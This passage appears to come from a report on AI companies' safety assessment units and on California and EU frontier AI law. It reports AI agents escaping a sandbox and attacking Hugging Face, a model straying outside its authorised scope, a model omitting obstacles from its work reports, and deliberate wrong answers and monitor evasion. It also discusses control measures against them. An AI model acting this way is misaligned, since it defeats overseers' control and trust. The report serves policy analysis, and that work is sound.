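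Any task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification before it starts, and OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. Requiring a justification addresses the July failure more directly than a stronger sandbox would, because OpenAI previously monitored an activity only if someone thought it was risky enough.

### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie safety cases to the deployment of a system. OpenAI wants to start making safety cases before there is a system to deploy. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

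The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the initial guidelines. Developers should:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment
- track whether models recognise tests, and set a level at which this blocks further work
- prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitors
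- use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and find its weaknesses
- store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them
- run live monitoring that can pause a run and call a person

A model changes throughout training, unlike an aircraft, whose design stays much the same while engineers argue about its safety. At the start of a training run, the developer therefore has to argue for the safety of a system that doesn't exist yet. The blocking level for test recognition is a good response to this problem because it lets staff check an assumption in the argument as training proceeds. Its obvious weakness is that a model may recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

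OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. So for now a developer could follow the guidelines with documentation that falls well short of a safety case. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model by staff or customers.

On 18 November, OpenAI published an account covering all three stages. During research, it relies mainly on containment through sandboxes with restricted permissions, virtual machines, network barriers and no live internet access. Containment is weaker during internal use because employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, and watches especially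 for models that bypass restrictions or send out confidential data. After release, the company has to deal with misuse as well as misalignment, across far more users.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that OpenAI depends more on alignment just as a model gains access to valuable systems. A mistaken judgement about the model's inclinations does little harm in a sealed test environment but could do a great deal when the model is working on the company's own code.

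### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite judging its cyber abilities Critical, so a dangerous ability alone did not rule out a launch. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its conduct. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misalignment, but its safeguard requirement can still lead to this decision. A model with Critical cyber abilities, which GPT-6.1 Astra presumably had, must have sufficient safeguards. If a model strays outside its authorised scope, that undermines the argument that it follows instructions, and the case for its safeguards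 must rely more on oversight and architecture.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product because of alignment results is some of the best evidence that such results can affect a launch. The results are also more trustworthy than good behaviour would have been, for the reasons that apply to Heron's 1,000 clean results. A model that oversteps its limits in a test has shown that it sometimes does so, and the finding is more worrying if the model suspected it was being watched.

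That makes the November release of GPT-6.2 Astra harder to judge. According to the passages thezvi quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI may well have fixed whatever was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring and showed more signs of recognising tests, so the similar scores deserve less confidence than they did in September.

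### Who does this work now

Much of the work has already passed to security and alignment teams. An assessment unit that spends weeks on a report can't respond to an alarm in 30 minutes, and a biologist who tests for weapons skills has no special insight into network barriers. OpenAI's list of research leaders after the July 2026 reorganisation did not include one for misalignment, which is presumably the alignment researchers' responsibility.

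The assignment OpenAI gave Apollo Research in November shows why one team would struggle to do everything. Mowshowitz reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. The kinds of evidence listed here are inferences from the claims and the access OpenAI promised.

| Claim | Main evidence needed |
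| --- | --- |
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert | Training data, rewards and records of interventions |
| Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion | Test results and new experiments |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Experiments on the monitors |

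Assessment units have traditionally tested models before launch, which mainly helps with the claim about strong tests. Much of the remaining evidence is with the engineers who ran the training and the staff who operate the monitoring.

It makes sense for specialists to run the barriers and alarms while one unit remains responsible for the overall safety argument, including whether it covers everything the models are doing. Before July, OpenAI had rated Sol's cyber abilities High, and it could have found out which of its runs had no monitoring. Neither fact was alarming by itself, but a unit that had both, and the authority to demand monitoring, might have closed the gap before the agents found it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could be that unit, since it already judges safeguards under version 2, but only if its remit clearly includes training runs and evaluations as well as launches.

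Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed industry-wide capability limits that a company could exceed only after proving that its safeguards were adequate, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026). They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Its results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that developers could soon struggle to meet such a condition.

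## How law has changed the units since 2025

Until 2025, assessment staff mostly followed rules that their own companies had written and could rewrite. Two laws have changed that. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

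Both laws require much of the work that a dedicated assessment unit does, and a company can now face penalties for doing that work badly or describing it falsely. Neither law requires a company to have such a unit or gives assessors a veto over a launch.

### What California requires

Most of SB 53 applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each company to publish and follow a safety framework.

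The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of the weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses what to promise on each. For example, SB 53 doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must stop a launch, or require a minimum amount of outside testing. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, for up to $1 million per violation. Each fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company this large, so the lawsuit itself would probably worry executives more.

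A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

This rule would have made the late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025 much harder to defend. Google called the Gemini release experimental, and SB 53 exempts models that a company shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them. But that exemption would be hard to claim for a model in an app open to the public.

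A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The requirement is useful for models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve actual deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

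Public accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describe no deaths or injuries, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI's agents broke out during a cyber evaluation, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply got past a barrier. A law on frontier AI incidents should cover that case more clearly.

The whistleblower rules are the part of SB 53 most directly about assessment staff. They protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or has broken the law's other rules. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it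 anyway.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally. That exception partly fixes a weakness in Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which complaints about decisions went to the officer who had approved them.

The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators. Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believed the real reason was how they had communicated with such evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if they were right, these rules might not have helped them, although California's general whistleblower law might have.

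### What the European code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's binding duties. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, though following the code isn't conclusive proof.

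The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. If they offer a qualifying model in the EU, they have the same legal duties as other providers and must demonstrate compliance another way.

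| | SB 53 | EU safety and security chapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Published, with explained redactions | Sent to the EU's AI Office unredacted; a summary published where necessary |
| Report at launch | Public, by the day of release | Sent to the AI Office by the day of release, with up to 15 business days' delay if the company sends an interim report |
| Outside evaluation | The company describes its approach and how far outsiders took part | The company includes the evaluators' available reports, or justifies not using any |
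| Incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Regular review | Framework every year | Framework every year; reports on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions |

The code contains the most detailed rules so far on who should do this work. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it has appointed:

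- a board committee or independent body to oversee the management of systemic risk
- executives who run research or products to manage the risks their work creates
- a separate executive, with no responsibility for research or products, to monitor that work and conduct risk assessments
- someone, such as a head of internal audit, to tell the board whether the whole process is adequate

The separate executive would make the biggest difference to an assessment unit. After OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation, the head of safety reported to Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety. If OpenAI treated Glaese as the executive in charge of risk assessment, the company would fall outside the presumption. It could give the role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, or argue that its arrangement works just as well. Still, the code gives a safety team a good argument against reporting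 to the people who build the models.

Signatories must also make sure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Seoul commitments had also called for "sufficient resources", but there was no regulator to check compliance.

The AI Office can check a company's risk assessment through the Model Report, which the company must write before it puts a model on the market. The company has to justify accepting the risk, state what would undermine that justification and describe how it decided to proceed. It must hand over all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It must also describe the access and resources it gave its own testers. The office can therefore learn whether a reassuring score came after two days of work or two months, which readers of a system card usually can't.

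Under the code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. METR's June 2026 work on GPT-5.6 Sol does not clearly meet this definition, because OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could have blocked some conclusions. Accenture may also have difficulty qualifying, since Anthropic pays it and the two already had a joint business group.

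The shortest deadline for reporting incidents applies to serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after learning that its model was involved. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description far better than any of California's incident descriptions. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

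### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, so it now works under two frameworks with different definitions.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
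| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
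| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, but none yet for manipulation |

OpenAI's new threshold for harm is more than a hundred times lower than the old one in money and at least twenty times lower in deaths. It comes from SB 53, except that SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that badly hurt 60 people without killing anyone would count under the law but not under OpenAI's stated figures. OpenAI introduces those figures with the word "including", which leaves room for other cases.

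The lower threshold hasn't made the capability levels stricter. The third cyber tier uses the definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra, and the second biology tier is essentially the old High. If Heron could help a criminal group cause $5 billion in damage but couldn't automate a whole attack on a well-protected target, the damage would count as severe under the legal framework, yet Heron might still be in its lowest cyber tier. Assessors would have to identify the problem through their wider judgement of the risk rather than from the tiers alone.

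The law has put harmful manipulation, such as election interference, back on OpenAI's list of risks, after the company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI's approach is still "exploratory", and it thinks monitoring after launch is a better response than testing beforehand, so the law has not yet led to a test that could delay a model's release.

The tiers for loss of control could matter more. A model reaches the second tier if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. When Astra was told to get answers wrong on purpose, OpenAI's monitor missed most of them. That result is direct evidence about which tier Astra belongs in, though it doesn't settle the matter. Under the Preparedness Framework, the result mainly affected how far OpenAI could trust its other tests.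 OpenAI describes these tiers too as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the document needs and manages the update process. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of Preparedness and several executives can propose changes, though OpenAI did not name a new head of Preparedness in its statement after the July reorganisation. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited.

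OpenAI Ireland is legally the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk there. Their oversight could be a significant check, since they answer for a company with its own legal duties. But OpenAI doesn't explain whether they could keep a model out of Europe after the parent company had approved it. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves a launch, and the framework doesn't mention the Irish board.

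OpenAI's wording is weaker than the code's in one place. Under the code, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update to a Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities (its inclinations) and affordances (its means of acting) haven't changed. OpenAI will skip the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", so a model that became more inclined to break rules but no more capable might not need an updated report. A separate duty to update a report when its argument no longer holds may cover such a case, but OpenAI should have kept the code's wording.

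### Why keep two frameworks

Anthropic made the same choice five months before OpenAI. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic's announcement of the framework did not list harmful manipulation, which OpenAI includes. Anthropic keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

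Microsoft instead expanded its existing Frontier Governance Framework to cover new dangers. In the same document, the company promises to pause development if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk. If this is also Microsoft's framework under SB 53, California could sue the company for breaking that promise.

There are good reasons to have two documents. The laws apply to models above certain computing thresholds, but a smaller model could also be dangerous. Companies may also want to change their own methods faster than a legal document allows. OpenAI says it uses the Preparedness Framework partly to advance the science, which requires some room for error.

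The less respectable reason is that SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its legal framework, so a cautious lawyer will keep ambitious promises out of it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that the company "may" seek outside input on its assessments, and it omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later it openly dropped the general pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave its reasons. SB 53's rules on changing and obeying a framework apparently didn't apply, because the policy was separate from the compliance framework. The law can still apply to a voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever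 a company makes them.

The second framework mostly requires staff to answer different questions with the same evidence. If Heron's developer sold it in California and the EU, the unit's biology results would go into its internal reports, the system card and the Model Report. The developer would then have to keep the Model Report up to date and give California a summary of any assessment of Heron's internal use. Companies can limit duplication because SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report and the EU code lets a Model Report refer to other documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the EU code's requirements with some of SB 53's, which suggests that one document can serve both.

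### Audits, other states and the White House

An earlier version of SB 53, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. The auditor's job would have been to check whether the company had substantially followed its own safety rules and to send the attorney general a summary. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill. Under the final law, California relies on companies' own reports, whistleblowers and complaints from outsiders to learn of breaches.

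Illinois's audit law fills some of that gap. The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in late May 2026, when CIO Dive reported that it would introduce third-party audits of model safety. The article does not give an effective date.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

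The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In May 2026, President Trump scrapped an order that would have created a voluntary review of models. He had been due to sign it that day, and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but an assessment unit whose chief executive signed it could still use it to argue for an audit.

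### Enforcement up to December 2026

Enforcement is poorly documented, partly because the laws keep many reports confidential. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027. Reports to the EU's AI Office are also confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face under either set of rules.

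In the best-known accusation under SB 53, the watchdog group filed a complaint in February 2026 about OpenAI's coding model, which OpenAI disputed. The group could publicise its complaint but not sue, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law. OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework, so it would now be harder to bring a case over a similar accusation about the Preparedness Framework.

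The European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by the start of December. The code's chairs and vice-chairs urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They praised the existing staff but said that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier.

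### Stronger units or more paperwork

People who think the law strengthens these units can cite protections that no voluntary framework provided. A company that misrepresents its assessors' findings now risks a penalty, and the assessors can report it to the state. The EU code also gives them a claim to resources and to a manager who doesn't run research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It thought the chapter might shape expectations worldwide.

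Anthropic described SB 53, California's law, as formalising practices that responsible companies already followed. If so, the law will mainly affect companies that published little or late. The European rules will probably change more for the best-run units, because they call for a separate risk executive and unredacted reports to a regulator.

The worry about paperwork is also reasonable, because the same biologists and security researchers who test a model may have to help write several accounts of it for different readers, often just before a launch, when they have the least time. Laws that punish companies for breaking their commitments also encourage them to make vague ones. xAI set its numerical limits for deployment two days before SB 53 took effect and dropped them six months later. There is no evidence that the law caused this, but a company trying to avoid lawsuits would have done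 the same.

Still, some of the paperwork is worth the time. A unit that has to write down what would invalidate its conclusion will probably think harder about it, provided it does so before the company sets a launch date. Someone at the AI Office also needs to read the report and ask difficult questions, because otherwise a company can satisfy the code with a well-written Model Report even if it tested the model poorly.

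The law has made it harder for companies to punish assessors or hide their work, but it has done less to increase the assessors' authority. A chief executive who has read their warning can still launch the model, as long as the company can defend the decision under its own framework. A stronger law would limit what companies can write in that framework, for instance by requiring them to state in advance which results would stop a launch.

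## Research group or compliance office

Most assessment staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are researchers, but a safety framework determines the questions they work on and the launch schedule sets their deadlines. Anthropic also uses researchers to test its models, and has added staff to track its commitments. It now wants people in that role to have a compliance background. Microsoft's arrangement looks most like a compliance office, because staff send a written recommendation to the executives who run AI governance, and internal auditors check the process.

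Unlike an ordinary research team, an assessment unit has to reach a conclusion. A research team could spend a year working out whether uplift trials with 20 volunteers are informative. The unit assessing Heron, the invented model from the opening section, has to interpret a result of 11 successes against 8 before the launch date, and executives may act on its finding within weeks. It also has to test the next model for the same dangers, even if the question is no longer interesting.

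The units also focus on nearer-term models. Google DeepMind's January 2026 job advert *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* describes Frontier Safety staff as working on current and next-generation models, while their colleagues in the wider AGI Safety and Alignment team work on more distant systems.

| Company | Who sets the agenda | Backgrounds | Reporting line | Deadlines | Outputs | Power over a launch |
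| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Leads for each danger, within the Preparedness Framework | Machine learning, security, biosecurity | Leads to the head of safety | Launches | Capability and Safeguards Reports, system cards | Advises; leadership decides |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), within the Responsible Scaling Policy | Research, programme management, compliance | Findings go to the RSO and chief executive; line management unknown | Launches; a Risk Report every three to six months | Risk Reports, system cards | RSO and chief executive decide |
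| Google DeepMind | Its own researchers, who write the framework | Machine learning, other sciences, economics, philosophy | Part of AGI Safety and Alignment | First external release | Framework updates, safety reports, research papers | Advises; an unnamed governance function decides |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews the framework | Unknown | Recommendation goes to AI governance executives | During training, before launch, then every six months | Risk grade and written recommendation | Advises; the executives decide |
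| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Results go to senior leaders | Before launch | Test results | Advises; senior leaders decide |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Preparedness, red-teaming, alignment, security | Director to Chief AI Officer | Before trial releases and launches | Public safety reports | Unclear whether the director can approve or block alone |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Model cards | Unknown |
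| Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though someone delayed GLM-5.3's weights |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A report on alignment and red-teaming | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Safety tests in a *Nature* paper | Unknown |

"Unknown" doesn't mean a company is hiding the answer. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, may well describe their testers' backgrounds in their own job adverts.

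Staff numbers are scarce. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai said its Safety Center had at least ten, who worked on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. When OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025, it described the team only as "small, high-impact".

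### What the job adverts ask for

OpenAI has advertised Preparedness as research from early on. It wanted applicants for one early job, *National Security Threat Researcher*, to have hands-on experience preventing security threats, preferably in cybersecurity, and some familiarity with software engineering. The recruit would design tests and keep refining them in a "fast-paced research environment".

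At that time the team reported directly to the chief technology officer, and *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, a job posting from August 2024, still described it that way. By November, an OpenAI posting with the same title listed the job under Safety Systems. The team had apparently stopped reporting directly to the chief technology officer within a few months of losing Aleksander Madry as its head.

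In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness to lead "core Preparedness research" and make sure test results informed launch decisions. The company asked for deep technical expertise and experience of rigorous evaluation, but not for a background in compliance or audit. Its other Preparedness adverts were also for technical posts, such as *Data Scientist, Preparedness* from June 2026.

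OpenAI still called Preparedness a "Safety Research team" in its job advert *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, which was online in July 2026. The early adverts had concentrated on misuse, but the threat modeller would also cover loss of control and AI self-improvement. The recruit would work with "Bio and Cyber Leads", so OpenAI evidently had leads for at least two areas before it reportedly broke up the central team at the end of that month. The job also included connecting the technical, governance and policy views of the company's frontier risks. This is close to the role that critics of the reorganisation thought had disappeared, but it is unclear whether OpenAI filled the post.

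Google DeepMind asks for the most academic background of the three. For its January 2026 positions, it sought extensive deep learning research experience and listed a PhD and papers at leading machine learning conferences among the useful extras. It valued general ability to assess future risks more than specialist knowledge of any one danger.

Later that year, Google DeepMind advertised a job, *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, leading a team that models severe risks. The person hired would also write the public safety reports and updates to the Frontier Safety Framework, and represent the assessors when Google reviewed a launch. Much of this is governance work, but Google wanted a researcher to do it. The minimum requirements were a PhD in economics, philosophy or a scientific subject, or equivalent experience, and three years of research on frontier safety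 or governance.

Anthropic looks for a different kind of person to do similar work. In January 2026, in Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wanted a "pragmatic generalist" who could quickly develop a deep understanding of catastrophic risk. In July Anthropic advertised a job with the same title but asked for at least eight years of running compliance or governance programmes in which a missed step had real consequences. The new manager would:

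- keep a record of every model and the obligations it triggers
- steer Risk Reports through testing, review and publication
- take changes to the policy through board approval
- attend the meetings that decide whether a model is ready to launch

The top of the salary range was $285,000 in January and $235,000 in July, so the July post may have been a second, narrower one rather than a rewrite of the first. Still, Anthropic had decided that at least one person close to its launch decisions should come from compliance.

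In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for a risk manager who knew systems safety engineering, the study of how accidents arise in complicated systems. The manager would run "fire drills" to find weaknesses in the procedures of its Responsible Scaling Policy and help the Responsible Scaling Officer brief the board. Compliance experience was optional. That July, *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team* described Anthropic's plans for one team to handle evaluations, safety cases and "independent oversight and assurance", and its hope of learning from nuclear security and aerospace. Such a team would partly be checking its own work, because it would both design the tests and provide assurance about them.

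It is harder to tell whether legal, audit and programme-management posts have grown, because a handful of adverts can't show how many people a company employs. Anthropic already had such posts in September 2024, when it advertised an *Audit and Compliance* job in its security department that covered expectations about AI safety as well as security. In January 2026 it wanted someone to work with independent assessors on security certificates, and also sought a manager for security projects that would help it meet its Responsible Scaling Policy. A month later it advertised a senior compliance job requiring at least ten years' experience, though that job appears to concern general compliance rather than the safety policy.

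This suggests growth at Anthropic, and the July advert is the clearest sign that this growth has reached the safety policy. The Preparedness and Frontier Safety adverts contain no comparable requirement. But those adverts would not show growth in other departments, and OpenAI's lawyers already manage the framework the company uses to comply with the law.

### Research or rules

The case for keeping assessment as research starts from how little anyone knows about the tests. Google DeepMind makes this point most plainly, though briefly, in its adverts, where it calls frontier risk assessment "still nascent" and describes the risks as "themselves, unclear". Its staff have to find ways to detect a danger before anyone has seen a real example of it. An approved list of tests can only cover dangers its author thought of, and even good tests soon become too easy.

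OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench because its staff distrusted GPT-6 Astra's perfect score. Someone who only had to record whether the model had passed would have had no reason to look further. In August 2026, OpenAI was still advertising for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* to "own the scientific validity" of its capability tests.

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argues that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and that the risks are inherently difficult to assess. He thinks developers therefore need internal auditors, independent of management, to judge whether the company's whole system for managing risk works and to report to the board.

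The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. It also recommends that several companies make their thresholds measurable, which would leave assessors less room to interpret an awkward result.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. The last point is the best argument for the research side, because an auditor who can't tell thorough elicitation from a token effort can confirm little more than that a report exists. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions, including how much technical information auditors need and how often they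 can audit without slowing the company too much.

The two positions can be combined, because Schuett wants auditors to check the assessors' work, not take it over. Researchers are the right people to decide whether Heron's laboratory trial was informative. Auditors without research training can check that the researchers tested the version Google or OpenAI released, finished on time, and covered every place where the model runs. Anthropic's missing filters on its contractors' platforms were the kind of failure these auditors could check for.

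The harder conflict is over who writes the thresholds and the finding. Google DeepMind has researchers write both because they understand the evidence best. People who put independence first would want someone else to write at least one of them, even someone with less expertise.

### The three lines of defence

The proposal in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) builds on a model that banks and many other large companies use to divide up risk management. In Schuett's description, the people who make a product form the first line and manage the risks they create. Specialists in the second line help them and challenge their work. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two and report to the board, whose part-time members would otherwise depend on what executives chose to tell them.

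In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence was about internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics object that second-line staff grow too close to the people pursuing profits, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them.

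"Three lines of defense against risks from AI" was published in December 2022, before any of these units existed, so assigning them to one of its lines takes some inference. Schuett put research leads and product managers in the first line, under executives such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He expected risk managers and lawyers to form the second line, and advised companies against giving that role to technical safety teams because they rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did roughly what he advised against, but his reason applies less to their units, whose researchers have the stated job of managing risk.

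OpenAI's second line also does first-line work. Its assessors challenge the people who build the models, but the head of Preparedness was also in charge of building safeguards. An assessor in that position has to judge safeguards that their own colleagues designed.

**Google DeepMind** separates these jobs better. In June 2026 it was recruiting people to its Gemini Safety team to build protections against severe risks. The Risk Assessment team, which judges whether such protections are enough, was in AGI Safety and Alignment. That makes Risk Assessment a fairly clear second line of defence, although its researchers also write the framework.

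Anthropic's testers and its Alignment Stress-Testing team belong in the second line. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has second-line duties, but Anthropic gave the job to its chief science officer, an executive whom Schuett would put at the top of the first line.

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk has a similar problem, because the director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who presumably also runs development. Microsoft's AI governance executives look like a second line, and its internal auditors are the clearest example of a third line at any of these companies. At Amazon, the security chief and the lawyer who hear the test results are in the second line, but it is unclear which line the testers belong to.

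**xAI's** risk owners are in the first line because they have to reduce the risks assigned to them, but the audits they did until June 2026 were third-line work. **Z.ai's** Safety Center is also in the first line, since it builds filters and other protections. **Alibaba** and **DeepSeek** have disclosed too little to place their staff with confidence.

Large technology companies already had internal audit teams in 2022, but Schuett thought these often neglected the risks AI posed to society. Smaller research labs usually had no such team, and he advised them to "bring internal audit to AI". Outside evaluators can do part of this work, but he warned that they may lack context, may not get sensitive information and usually see the company at only one point in time. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic addresses much of this problem, though an internal auditor would also have a standing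 duty to report to the board.

### What outside ratings measure

In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the practice, and 100% if the company had carried it out in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic got 35% overall, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". It had updated its ratings by July 2026, so these scores describe the companies as of July 2025.

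The Future of Life Institute's index covers more ground, with 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies for its Summer 2026 edition, each in the areas they knew best. Three areas bear most directly on assessment units:

- **Risk Assessment** covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before launch, and rewards for finding flaws.
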